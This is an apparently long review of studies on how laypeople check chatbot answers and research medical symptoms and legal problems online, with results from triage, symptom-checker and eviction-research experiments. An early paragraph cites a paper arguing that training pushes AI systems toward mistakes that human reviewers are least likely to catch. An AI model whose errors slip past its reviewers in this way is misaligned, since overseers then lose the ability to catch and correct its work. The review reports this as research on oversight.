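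The checker contributed little to 20 of those 72 successes, because GPT-3.5 gave the right answer during the conversation, despite having been wrong when the researchers first asked it. In another 40, people got it to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from what it told them, or both. Looking for contradictions doesn't work on a model that makes the same mistake every time or deceives competently, because its answers are consistent.

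Half of the 192 participants also read arguments that GPT-3.5 had written for each of the two options. They were more accurate than the other participants on the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong. This result is promising, but it came from an unplanned analysis, and the overall difference in accuracy between the groups (73% against 69%) was not statistically significant.

The table assumes that the checker's skill stays the same as the assistant improves, which may be too optimistic. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper about AI systems that carry out safety research, argues that training shifts these systems' mistakes toward the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. If reviewers reward work they find no fault in, training removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the others. The share of errors caught would then fall as the threshold rises.

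The threshold applies only if all mistakes are equally harmful and the checker's decision is final. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as overturning a right one, the required ratio is ten times smaller. A checker can also refer doubtful answers to an expert instead of replacing them. If an assistant is right 75% of the time, then out of 100 answers the checker in the example would flag 10 of the 25 wrong ones and about 11 of the 75 right ones. An expert who settled those 21 cases correctly would raise the accuracy to 85% while reviewing only about a fifth of the answers.

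### An earlier, more hopeful result

In 2022 the same kind of experiment seemed to go much better. Bowman and colleagues gave people hard multiple-choice questions and let them question an AI assistant freely. On both specialised exam questions and reading comprehension under a time limit, people with the assistant scored about 10 points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Participants described cross-examining the model, for example by asking for specific facts or restarting the conversation to see whether it gave the same answer.

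Recchia and colleagues reviewed the transcripts and found little sign that cross-examination had helped on the exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. Longer conversations were also associated with wrong answers in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

People often seem to have answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and deferred to the model if they didn't. This strategy easily passes the deference threshold, because someone who overrules the model only when sure of the facts will rarely overturn a correct answer. But it depends on the person knowing things the model doesn't, and each new model leaves fewer of them. It also can't catch the model's errors on questions the person knows nothing about, where a lay judge most needs help.

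The transcripts leave open whether cross-examination helped. People probably asked more about the harder questions, so longer conversations would go with wrong answers even if each message helped a little. The suggested strategy cannot explain the reading comprehension result, since nobody knew the stories in advance. On that task, conversation length was not significantly related to accuracy. People may have been better than the model at judging which details of a story mattered, while the model could read the whole text in the time allowed.

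### Checking only the doubtful answers

A better way to get past the threshold is to check only the answers most likely to be wrong. Jain and colleagues did this by running their AI fact-checker up to 50 times on each sentence and measuring its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. They kept the AI's verdict when at least about 62% of the runs agreed, and human raters decided the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences.

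On the full set, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the raters 75.1%, so having people check everything would have lowered accuracy. To improve on the AI there, the share of its errors that raters corrected would have to be about 7 times the share of its correct verdicts that they overturned. On the 280 doubtful sentences, where the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, the required ratio falls to about 1.5. Raters who saw the AI's evidence but not its verdict overturned 20.7% of its correct verdicts on these sentences, so they had to correct about 32% of its errors to beat it, and they corrected 64%. If they had overturned correct verdicts at the same rate on the full set, accuracy would have fallen even if they had corrected every error.

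Accuracy was 89.3% when the AI's verdicts were used for sentences where it was confident and the majority vote of unaided raters was used for sentences where it was unsure, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. It rose to 91.3% when the raters could also see the AI's evidence. The method worked because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy and because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the difficult sentences.

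In a later round with more practised raters, showing them the evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the doubtful sentences. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence significantly reduced that accuracy.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also compared several kinds of supporting information for people deciding whether an AI's answer was right. People given a language model's explanation accepted more answers and were worse at detecting errors than those who worked from source material. They did not rate the explanation as more trustworthy than the source document, but they came to place more trust in the AI that had given the answers.

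People seem to have little idea which of an AI's answers to check unless they see some sign of how uncertain it is. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared different ways of showing that uncertainty. Without such a cue, people did not check wrong answers detectably more often than right ones. When they saw a single cue for the whole answer, they reported searching the web for 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. That is an improvement, but about half of the wrong answers still went unchecked.

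### Who decides to check

Recchia and colleagues paid people to research every question. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let their 199 participants decide whether to do any research. Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions on a page that showed a chatbot's answer and a button that opened a Google search. The chatbot was right on three of the six, with the three chosen at random for each person. A browser extension recorded which pages people opened.

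For all six questions, 82 people opened ordinary web pages (not chatbots or AI summaries), while 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, but whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked its answer.

Trust in chatbots made people more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Doubting that the chatbot could handle a question had the opposite effect. Both attitudes changed how often people deferred to the chatbot but didn't help them choose when to do so. By contrast, people who knew more terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" did better when the chatbot was wrong and not significantly worse when it was right.

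Opening more ordinary web pages did not predict better answers. The questions made this result more likely, because the researchers chose the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. For example, one question asks which non-primate animals first showed that they could recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants, which many web pages also give, because a 2006 study of elephants became better known than a 2001 study of bottlenose dolphins. A quick search could easily confirm the mistake, and catching it required comparing the dates of the studies, which takes patience more than expertise.

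People who consulted other AI sources more often, such as a second chatbot or an AI summary, were more accurate overall. Yazan and colleagues conclude that checking one AI against another may be a good strategy. Their data support this only weakly, because individuals were no more accurate on questions where they used these sources more than usual. People who habitually consult several AI tools may just be better at this kind of task.

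Half of the participants used a version of the chatbot that called each question "amazing", used emojis and offered to keep exploring the topic. They were more likely to agree with its wrong answers than people who used the neutral version, although the difference in their accuracy was not statistically significant. When asked afterwards how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven of the 199 people mentioned its tone, and four of those seven said its cheerfulness made them trust it less.

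## Diagnosing medical cases with internet search and symptom checkers

Most people have been ill or looked after someone who was, so they often have a first guess about what is causing a set of symptoms before they search. Participants in the checking experiments probably had few opinions about contract law or Lojban before they read a chatbot's answer. Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, measured how much an internet search improves these first guesses about symptoms.

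They used a survey company to recruit a sample of 5,000 US adults that matched the national population by age, sex and region. Each person read one of 48 vignettes and imagined that it described a close family member. The vignettes were under 50 words and used simple language. They covered common complaints such as viral illness and serious ones such as heart attack, but left out very obscure presentations.

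Participants listed the three diagnoses they thought most likely and made a triage choice between emergency care, seeing a doctor within a day, seeing a doctor within a week, and letting the problem get better on its own. They then searched the internet however they liked, for 12.1 minutes on average, and answered again. Levine and Mehrotra counted a diagnosis as correct if any of the three was right. Their main analysis merged the four triage options into two, care within a day and anything less urgent.

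For comparison, 21 primary care physicians at Harvard answered from experience, without the internet.

| | Laypeople before search | Laypeople after search | Physicians | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 49.8% | 54.0% | 95.7% | 4.2 / 45.9 = 9% |
| Triage | 74.5% | 74.1% | 91.2% | −0.4 / 16.7 = −2% |

The small drop in triage accuracy was not statistically significant, but the gain in diagnostic accuracy was. The 9% figure may still be too high, because no group answered twice without searching, and some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. Giving the physicians internet access would hardly change the result, since even a perfect score from them would only lower the share from 9% to 8%.

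Unlike GPQA's low non-expert score, the small gain here owes nothing to question selection, since nobody had removed the vignettes that laypeople could solve.

Triage seems to require less medical knowledge than diagnosis. Before searching, participants named the right condition in 40% of the emergency vignettes but triaged 87% correctly. They could often tell that something was seriously wrong without knowing what it was. On vignettes where self-care was enough, they did better at diagnosis (67%) and worse at triage (69%).

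### Answers corrected and answers spoiled

The gain of 4.2 points is the difference between two larger numbers. Searching led 478 people (9.6%) from a wrong diagnosis to a right one and 268 people (5.4%) from a right diagnosis to a wrong one. The other two groups follow from the overall scores:

| | Right after search | Wrong after search |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before search** | 2,222 (44%) | 268 (5%) |
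| **Wrong before search** | 478 (10%) | 2,032 (41%) |

Of the people who started with a wrong diagnosis, 19% corrected it. Of those who started with a right one, 11% lost it.

Levine and Mehrotra report that 85% of participants kept their original diagnosis. They call this anchoring, which means sticking to a first judgment despite new information, and suggest that people may have searched for support for what they already thought. The 85% is probably too high, because the 15% counted as changing their diagnosis all went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Nobody appears to have swapped one wrong diagnosis for another, which is hard to believe when 5,000 people are listing diagnoses in their own words. The 85% is more likely the share of people whose answers stayed right or stayed wrong.

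Anchoring is also a problem only for people whose first judgment is wrong. The 2,222 people who were right both times had good reason not to change their minds.

Searching did not change participants' average confidence, which stayed at 3.8 on a five-point scale, or their average anxiety, which stayed at 3.3. The unchanged anxiety is some evidence against the common worry that looking up a headache will convince people they have a brain tumour. But the cases involved imaginary relatives, and a person with a real headache might react differently.

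After adjustment for other characteristics, participants who rated their own health as poor were 16 points more accurate at diagnosis than those who rated it as excellent, and women were 9 points more accurate than men. Education made no statistically significant difference. Levine and Mehrotra suggest that experience of illness and of caring for others helps. If so, a lay judge with several chronic conditions may be better at this task than one with an advanced degree in an unrelated field.

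### Minor ailments

A Dutch experiment found a much larger benefit from searching. Kwakernaak, Eekhof and colleagues (2019), in *Patients' Use of the Internet to Find Reliable Medical Information*, asked 189 members of a consumer association's survey panel to identify one of four minor ailments. Among the 155 who searched online, accuracy rose from 11% to 44%. The study had no doctors for comparison, but searching closed 37% of the gap between participants and doctors if doctors would have identified every case, and more if they would have missed some.

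The other 34 people skipped the search, saying they recognised the condition, but only nine of them (26%) were right.

The two studies' results differ partly because Levine and Mehrotra's participants already got half of their vignettes right, which left less room for improvement. They also had three guesses, whereas Kwakernaak and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it listed several diagnoses. But even among people whose first answer was wrong, 40% corrected it in the Dutch study, compared with 19% in the American one.

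The Dutch participants were unusually well educated, and all of them already used the internet for medical information. The medical conditions tested may matter more than the participants' backgrounds. Most people don't know the word "xanthelasma", so they can't give it as a first answer, but they may recognise the condition when they see a photograph of it online. Most people have already heard of a heart attack, so searching adds little if the hard part is deciding whether the symptoms fit.

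This suggests that search works best for conditions that people can recognise from a picture or find with a distinctive word. The results for the four ailments only partly support the idea. (The last figure in the table follows from the other three and the overall total.)

| Condition | How participants saw it | Correct after search |
|---|---|---|
| Carpal tunnel syndrome, a squeezed nerve in the wrist | Text | 68% |
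| Xanthelasma, yellowish deposits on the eyelids | Picture | 66% |
| Seborrheic keratosis, a harmless wart-like growth | Picture | 20% |
| Benign paroxysmal positional vertigo, brief dizziness when the head moves | Text | 25% |

One picture was easy to identify and the other was hard, and the same was true of the two written descriptions. Kwakernaak and colleagues suggest that xanthelasma and carpal tunnel syndrome were easier because fewer other conditions resemble them. Dizziness has many causes, and a seborrheic keratosis can look like skin cancer. A picture or a word is useful to a searcher if it points to one condition and not to several. (A yes-or-no question about whether a treatment works is easier to search for in this respect, because it supplies the name of the treatment.)

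Many people who saw the seborrheic keratosis guessed melanoma or another skin cancer, and 61% of that group then searched for a suspected diagnosis instead of the symptoms. Many still believed it was cancer afterwards. Kwakernaak and colleagues see this as confirmation bias and recommend that doctors tell patients to search for symptoms. Across all four ailments, 50% of the people who searched for symptoms found the right answer, compared with 31% of those who searched for a suspected diagnosis, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for the condition and other factors. People searched for a suspected diagnosis mostly on the hardest case, so this experiment doesn't show that the advice works, though it may be sensible.

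The quality of the websites mattered more. Among people who used at least one high-quality site, typically one run by a hospital or a doctors' association, 64% were right, compared with 34% of those whose best site was of intermediate quality and 52% of those who used only poor ones. The adjusted odds of a correct answer were about 7.5 times as high with a high-quality site as with only poor ones, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 30. People could list up to four sites and were classified by the best one, so those who used more sites were more likely to be placed in the top group.

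### Symptom checkers

A symptom checker is an app or website that takes a person's symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses, how urgently to seek care, or both. Unlike an ordinary search, it can ask about symptoms the user didn't think to mention and compare several conditions at once.

On average, though, symptom checkers are no better at triage than laypeople. In *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, Schmieding, Mörgeli and colleagues (2021) asked 91 Americans to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care for 45 vignettes on which other researchers had already tested 15 symptom checkers. The laypeople were right 60.9% of the time on average and the symptom checkers 58.0%, although the five best checkers beat most of the laypeople. The laypeople took about 20 minutes for the whole set, less than half a minute per vignette.

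Symptom checkers and laypeople had similar averages but made different kinds of mistakes. The checkers recognised 81% of emergencies and laypeople 68%. But the checkers sent 25% of the self-care cases to emergency care, while laypeople sent only 4%. Four of the 15 checkers never recommended self-care, and one of those four recommended emergency care for everyone.

Within each level of urgency, vignettes that were hard for laypeople were not noticeably harder for symptom checkers than other vignettes. This suggests that combining the two could help, since a second opinion is most useful when it doesn't fail on the same cases as the first.

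*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of triage decisions. Accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90.0% for symptom checkers, from 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and from 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople.

These ranges are not directly comparable. The ranges for symptom checkers and language models include scores of individual products, but the range for laypeople includes only group averages, and individual laypeople must have varied much more. The tests also differed. One app, Symptomate, scored 11.5% in one study and 77.8% in another, so a single score is weak evidence of an app's accuracy. In 17 of the 19 studies, the reviewers found a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one respect, most often because the researchers had used clear-cut invented cases. Levine and Mehrotra's study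 is among the 19. The review presumably used their score for picking the exact level of urgency, because 74% would be well above the top of the range for laypeople.

The average results by level of urgency are more informative:

| Correct level of care | Symptom checkers | Language models | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Non-emergency care | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
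| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

The language models told almost everyone without an emergency to see a doctor. This advice was correct for people who needed one, but nearly everyone who could have stayed at home got it too. A model like this will score well or badly depending on how many self-care cases a test includes.

### What people do with the advice

All these scores are for tools working alone, but a person using one still has to decide whether to follow its advice. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, studied that decision in a randomised trial with 600 people in Germany. Each participant read one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care, and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. Participants then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, one of the best symptom checkers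 in earlier tests, and chose again.

Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% among people who saw Ada's advice, but barely changed among those who saw ChatGPT's, going from 54.8% to 54.2%. Ada alone got 19 of the 27 cases right (70%). Its users closed about two-thirds of the gap between their initial accuracy and the app's, and would have done slightly better by copying its advice every time.

Almost all of the difference between the two tools came from self-care cases. Before seeing any advice, participants got only 13% of these right in the Ada group and 16% in the ChatGPT group, because they sent nearly all the other self-care patients to a doctor. Accuracy rose to 37% with Ada's advice and fell to 8% with ChatGPT's. ChatGPT tended to make the same mistake as the participants, so its advice confirmed their errors.

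Anchoring was common here too, as 73% of people kept their first choice after seeing Ada's advice and 83% did after seeing ChatGPT's. The trial's published counts are inconsistent, so we can't reliably tell how often people rejected good advice versus bad advice. The counts list 170 people in the Ada group who started with a wrong answer and received correct advice, but only about 141 of the 301 people in that group started with a wrong answer.

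Kopka and colleagues interviewed another 24 people and learned more about how advice goes unused. Some were confident enough in their own view that they saw no reason to consult anything. Others found the advice overwhelming or contradictory and decided to see a doctor quickly. One participant had been fairly sure that a case wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possible diagnoses first. The participant still thought those diagnoses could be ruled out but no longer felt sure about waiting.

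### Chatbots and their users

In Kopka and colleagues' trial, the researchers entered the symptoms into the tools and showed participants the output. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which people talked to the chatbots directly, and the results were much worse.

The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each of them up to two of ten scenarios written by three doctors. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios also included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions for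 each scenario, and naming any one of them counted as correct.

Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service (NHS) website. AI summaries in search results were still uncommon at the time of the experiment.

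The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when researchers gave them the full scenarios. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users were correct, about 47% of the control group would be.

The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. The four groups of participants averaged 43.0%, or 0.29 after correction for guessing, and chatbot users did not differ significantly from the control group. Participants tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, unlike those in Kopka and colleagues' trial, who sent too many self-care cases to a doctor.

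Bean and colleagues conclude on the project's website that people are better off using online searches or their own judgment. For naming conditions, the experiment supports this for the three models they tested. But it doesn't show how much searching helped, because nobody answered before searching and the control group could combine search with what they already knew.

### Where the information was lost

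Bean and colleagues saved the conversations, which show where the models' knowledge was lost. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. On average, about 26 percentage points of accuracy were lost because the model never suggested a correct condition, and at least another 34 because the user left a correct suggestion out of the final answer.

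The first loss was partly due to incomplete descriptions. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the user's first message left out important information in 16. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

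Laypeople often cannot know which details are important. Two people described the same headache to GPT-4o in similar terms, with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that it had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. The correct diagnosis was bleeding around the brain, and a sudden, severe headache is a warning sign of it.

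*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's own account and a ready-made case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history, which means asking the patient questions. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the history matched the final one in 66 cases. Much of a doctor's skill is knowing what to ask, and a person typing into a search box or chatbot has to manage without it. Levine and Mehrotra's participants didn't have to work out which symptoms to include, because two doctors had already chosen them for the vignettes.

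The second and larger loss happened when users chose between suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 39% were correct. They therefore picked correct conditions only slightly more often than if they had chosen from the chatbots' suggestions at random. Some users judged the advice by how it was delivered, including one who said the AI seemed pretty confident.

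The scoring may exaggerate this loss somewhat. An answer was marked correct if any condition it listed matched, which favored longer lists, and users listed very few conditions. But the same rule applied to the control group, so it doesn't explain why people with chatbots did worse than people without them. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that an NHS page on gallstones describes the full pattern of symptoms, which readers can compare with their own case, whereas a chatbot's reply depends on what the user has told it.

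Some users managed well. In one conversation about kidney stone pain, Llama 3 misunderstood the symptoms at first, but the user steered it to the right conclusion. Another user held back some information and used it later to test the model's suggestions. This resembles the cross-examination that participants described in Bowman and colleagues' experiments, but it was rare.

When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients also had difficulty with different scenarios than people did. Developers who test medical chatbots only on simulated patients will therefore overestimate how well the public can use them.

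### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now well out of date. Current models have more medical knowledge, but that alone can't help much, since the old ones already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the full scenario. A newer chatbot would help its users more by asking better questions and making clear which of its suggestions best fits the symptoms. Newer models may well do both, but tests with people are needed to show it.

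One trial used somewhat newer models and a design close to Levine and Mehrotra's. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is the registration for this trial, which ran from April to July 2025 with 6,360 adults. Participants read one of 48 vignettes, listed up to three diagnoses and chose a level of care. They then answered again after using either a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models. The researchers also tested 33 experienced physicians on the same vignettes, so the share of the gap between laypeople and physicians closed by search and by a chatbot can be calculated from a single experiment.

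Two of the trial's exclusion rules could affect that comparison. The researchers excluded people who answered "don't know", which raises the accuracy of both groups. They also excluded anyone who finished in under three minutes in the search group or six minutes in the chatbot group, and the stricter limit may have removed more of the careless participants from the chatbot group.

People with some medical training seem to get much more from a language model than laypeople do. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), 68 students, typically in their eighth semester, worked through cases with or without a model. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85% and 0%.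 The students were not experts in rheumatology, but unlike Bean and colleagues' participants, they had the vocabulary to describe a case and enough knowledge to weigh the model's suggestions. The trial had no group of laypeople, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit depended on that knowledge.

Newer tools also make mistakes. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports 960 responses to variations on 60 vignettes written by clinicians. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as stroke but underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies in the test. It advised people with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get assessed within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. *Evaluation format,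 not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such failures depend partly on how researchers set up the test.

Neither result shows what a patient would do with the advice. Levine and Mehrotra's laypeople recognised the urgency of 87% of emergencies before searching, though their vignettes were different and they only had to choose care within a day to be counted as correct. In cases like these, people might do better by anchoring on their first impression than by trusting the chatbot.

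## Researching a legal problem online

Laypeople in Levine and Mehrotra's study could usually tell that a medical emergency was urgent, even when they couldn't name the condition. By contrast, people who research legal problems seem to learn something about their rights but don't notice that they need to act quickly. The main evidence is Denvir's *Online and in the know?* (2016), an experiment in which 208 students in England researched a made-up housing or employment problem online.

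### Better answers, wrong next steps

Denvir started from the puzzle that young people had more access to the internet than any other age group but were less likely to use it when they had a legal problem. The experiment tested what happened when they did use it. Students answered questions about the people in a scenario, searched the web while Denvir logged what they did, and then answered the questions again. Denvir told them to take their time and treat the problem as their own.

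The first 100 participants were undergraduates at University College London. Advicenow's *How successful are people at using the internet to find solutions*, a summary on a British legal information site, reports that searching significantly increased their number of correct answers, though a significant increase can still be small. Notes on Denvir's early results in Stanford Law School's *Is the Internet the place for legal help?* give some idea of what the students learned. Before searching, they knew little about whether a landlord could evict someone without a court order or send employees to remove a tenant, and they were unsure what counted as breaking a lease. Afterwards, their knowledge of housing law had improved in all areas, though they were still uncertain about who can evict a tenant.

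Despite the instructions, students typically searched for less than ten minutes, and they spent under a minute on the average page. They relied on whatever came up first in the search results. Some chose Yahoo Answers, where anyone could reply to a question, over reliable sources, and some used American websites for a problem in English law.

Knowing more about their rights did not lead the students to the right action. After searching, they put more weight on settling informally and failed to recognise an urgent need for advice. Talking to a landlord is often a sensible first step, but it doesn't extend a court deadline. The students also seem to have gained little confidence in dealing with the problem.

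Denvir is more pessimistic in the final paper than in the early results, concluding that reading legal information online does not directly translate into better knowledge of rights or of how to handle a problem. Both findings can be true, because an average can rise while many people learn nothing or replace a right answer with a wrong one. The full sample was also twice as large as the early one, and Denvir had planned to include school pupils aged 15 to 18, who may have found the task harder.

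Undergraduates at a selective university are probably better than most people at finding and reading information, so the early results may overstate how well the general public would do. But these students weren't at risk of losing their homes, and a tenant who was would probably search for longer than ten minutes.

### An eviction notice in San Francisco

Hagan (2016), in *The User Experience of the Internet as a Legal Help Service*, gave Americans a similar problem. They had to imagine coming home to an eviction notice on the door, then work out online what to do within five minutes. Hagan recruited them in 2014 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Fifty-three people started the survey and 31 finished it. Their search terms show that the home was in San Francisco, the notice gave them two weeks to leave, and the landlord apparently wanted to charge somebody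 else a higher rent.

A tenant in this position first has to find the right search terms. One participant typed "can a landlord kick you out in order to charge someone higher rent california", which describes the problem clearly but contains none of the terms a lawyer would use. The most important rule here is "just cause", which means that a landlord needs one of a fixed list of reasons to evict. Some participants complained that it was hard to know which keywords to use.

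People searching online can also find the law of the wrong state. Most American landlord and tenant law is state law, and a few of Hagan's participants ended up on pages about Maine or Wisconsin. In Wisconsin, a landlord can give 14 days' notice to a month-to-month tenant who hasn't paid the rent, so a California tenant who read about that rule might think a two-week notice was normal. California has no such rule. A landlord there who wants to end a month-to-month tenancy must generally give 30 days' notice, or 60 if the tenant has lived there for at least a year. For unpaid rent, the notice can be as short as three days.

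Most participants found pages about the right state, although Hagan treats jurisdiction as a serious problem. Of the 36 people who described their searches, 29 visited a government site about California, three visited a government site for somewhere else, and four visited the site of a community group outside California. Some people may also have read private law firms' pages about other states.

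San Francisco has its own rules, so finding the right state's law isn't enough. Most landlords in the city need a just cause to evict, and wanting a higher rent isn't one. In 2014, a tenant who read only the state's rules would have concluded that the notice was too short but that a new one giving 60 days would be valid. The tenant might then have prepared to move out, even though city law probably gave them a right to stay.

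The law also changes, and old pages stay online. Since 2020, California has required a just cause for evicting most tenants who have lived in their home for at least a year. On a page written before then, a tenant may read that landlords in cities without their own protections need no reason to evict. That was correct at the time, and a layperson who doesn't check the date won't see anything wrong with it.

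The 2020 law also has exceptions for homes built in the last 15 years, many single-family houses owned by individuals, and tenants who share a kitchen or bathroom with a live-in owner. A tenant who reads only the general rule won't know that the building's age matters. Bean and colleagues' participants likewise had trouble knowing which symptoms to mention.

Even a tenant who finds the current rule and all its exceptions still has to apply it to the facts. Suppose the notice gives a reason the city allows, such as the landlord wanting to move in. The rule requires the landlord to give that reason in good faith. The tenant can find this requirement online, but whether this landlord meets it depends on evidence such as messages or an advertisement for the flat. A lawyer would know what evidence to look for and how judges have treated similar cases.

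Finally, the tenant has to act. A landlord can't remove anyone with just a notice on the door and must first win an eviction case in court. A tenant who learns that the notice is invalid may therefore feel safe and ignore the court papers that arrive later. But a tenant who fails to respond in time can lose by default, however good their defence was. The deadline to respond also changed, from five court days to ten, at the start of 2025. Denvir's students made a similar mistake when they learned about their rights but missed the urgency.

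Asked what they would do with more time, 26 of Hagan's 36 participants said they would keep searching the internet. Five would look for free legal services and three would try to hire a lawyer, so at most eight (22%) would have gone to a professional next. Four thought their five minutes had been enough or nearly enough.

Participants were nevertheless fairly confident. On average, they rated their confidence at 79 out of 100 for knowing their rights and 70 for knowing what steps to take. Hagan describes many of them as overconfident. This is plausible, particularly for those who relied on another state's law, but the ratings can't establish it without a score for how much people understood. The ratings also don't show that searching made people confident, because participants already rated their internet skills at 97 out of 100.

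Lawyers have some of the same difficulties, though fewer of them. Hagan describes a 2008 experiment by Newman and Doherty in which lawyers and non-lawyers looked for answers in online legal databases. The non-lawyers ran into a problem every four minutes on average and the lawyers every nine. The non-lawyers also took longer and completed fewer tasks, partly because the sites used categories that made sense only to someone with legal training. Non-lawyers who got confused often picked a link at random.

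The bar exam questions that Recchia and colleagues used were easier to research in one important way, because each came with a full set of facts and two possible answers.

### Judging legal websites

Hagan also sent participants to three websites and asked them to look for help with the eviction notice on each. One belonged to the California courts, one to the legal publisher Nolo, and the third was Yahoo Answers. Participants then rated the sites from 0 to 100:

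| Website | Usefulness | Ease of use | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| California courts' self-help site | 77 | 80 | 86 |
| Nolo | 58 | 57 | 65 |
| Yahoo Answers | 32 | 44 | 24 |

Most lawyers would probably rank the three sites in the same order. People liked the courts' site because it was official and covered only California law. They criticised Nolo for advertising and for trying to sell them books, and many thought Yahoo Answers was full of unqualified opinions. A minority valued Yahoo Answers anyway because they could read about people who had been in the same situation.

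Denvir's students used a site that Hagan's participants trusted very little. This is partly because the two groups behaved differently, as only two of Hagan's 36 searchers went to a forum of this kind on their own. The tasks also differed. Someone who has to rate a website will think about whether it is reliable, whereas someone with a problem may click on the first result and start reading.

People also judge whether a site is official by its appearance, which is easy to fake. Hagan read complaints about Immigration Direct, a private company that charged people for help with immigration forms. Many reviewers had paid $149 or more before finding out that the government provides the forms free. They had mistaken the company for a government agency because it came first in their Google results and its website displayed American flags and the Statue of Liberty. From June 2013, the home page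 stated in large text that the company had no connection with the government, but people kept making the same mistake. The reviewers all had a reason to complain, so their reviews don't show what share of visitors the site misled.

In *Seeking Legal Help Online*, Szczepanska and Blomkamp (2020) studied 15 people in Australia for Justice Connect, a legal charity. They deliberately chose people often assumed to be bad at using online resources, including recent migrants, single parents, people with disabilities and people living outside cities. Participants researched problems with debt, work, housing and remote court hearings.

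The non-experts were capable and determined searchers. Most began with a Google search that described the problem in everyday language, although some looked for the name of an organisation that could help. They felt confident about which sites to trust. They struggled later, when they had to understand legal jargon, work out the procedure or decide how the information applied to them. If this overwhelmed them, they started looking for a professional.

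Szczepanska and Blomkamp found that education, language, disability and location did not determine how likely someone was to use online legal resources. Previous experience with the law and confidence in handling problems alone mattered more. The study's fifteen participants are far too few to rule out an effect of education, but the finding fits Levine and Mehrotra's suggestion that experience of illness helps people diagnose it. Someone who has been through an eviction, for example, knows that court papers have deadlines.

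### Advice from a lawyer or a language model

Reading advice about one's own case differs from reading a website because the adviser has already chosen the rule and applied it to the facts. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments, with 288 people in total, on how laypeople respond to such advice. The advice concerned UK traffic, planning and property law, and came from either a lawyer or a language model.

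In the first experiment, 100 people rated how willing they would be to act on each piece of advice, from 1 to 9. Half knew where the advice came from. The other half were significantly more willing to act on the language model's advice than on the lawyers'. A second experiment with 78 people, none of whom knew the source, found the same preference.

In the third experiment, another 110 people tried to say which advice came from a lawyer and which from a model. They scored 0.59, where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1, or 0.18 after correcting for guessing. This is slightly better than chance and would not protect them much if one source were less reliable than the other.

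The experiments measured people's willingness to act on advice, which doesn't show whether the advice was accurate. The advice they preferred may have been better, worse or equally good. Participants also did no searching, so the results don't show what they would have thought after checking the advice. Schneiders and colleagues discuss the complexity of the language as one possible influence on people's reactions.

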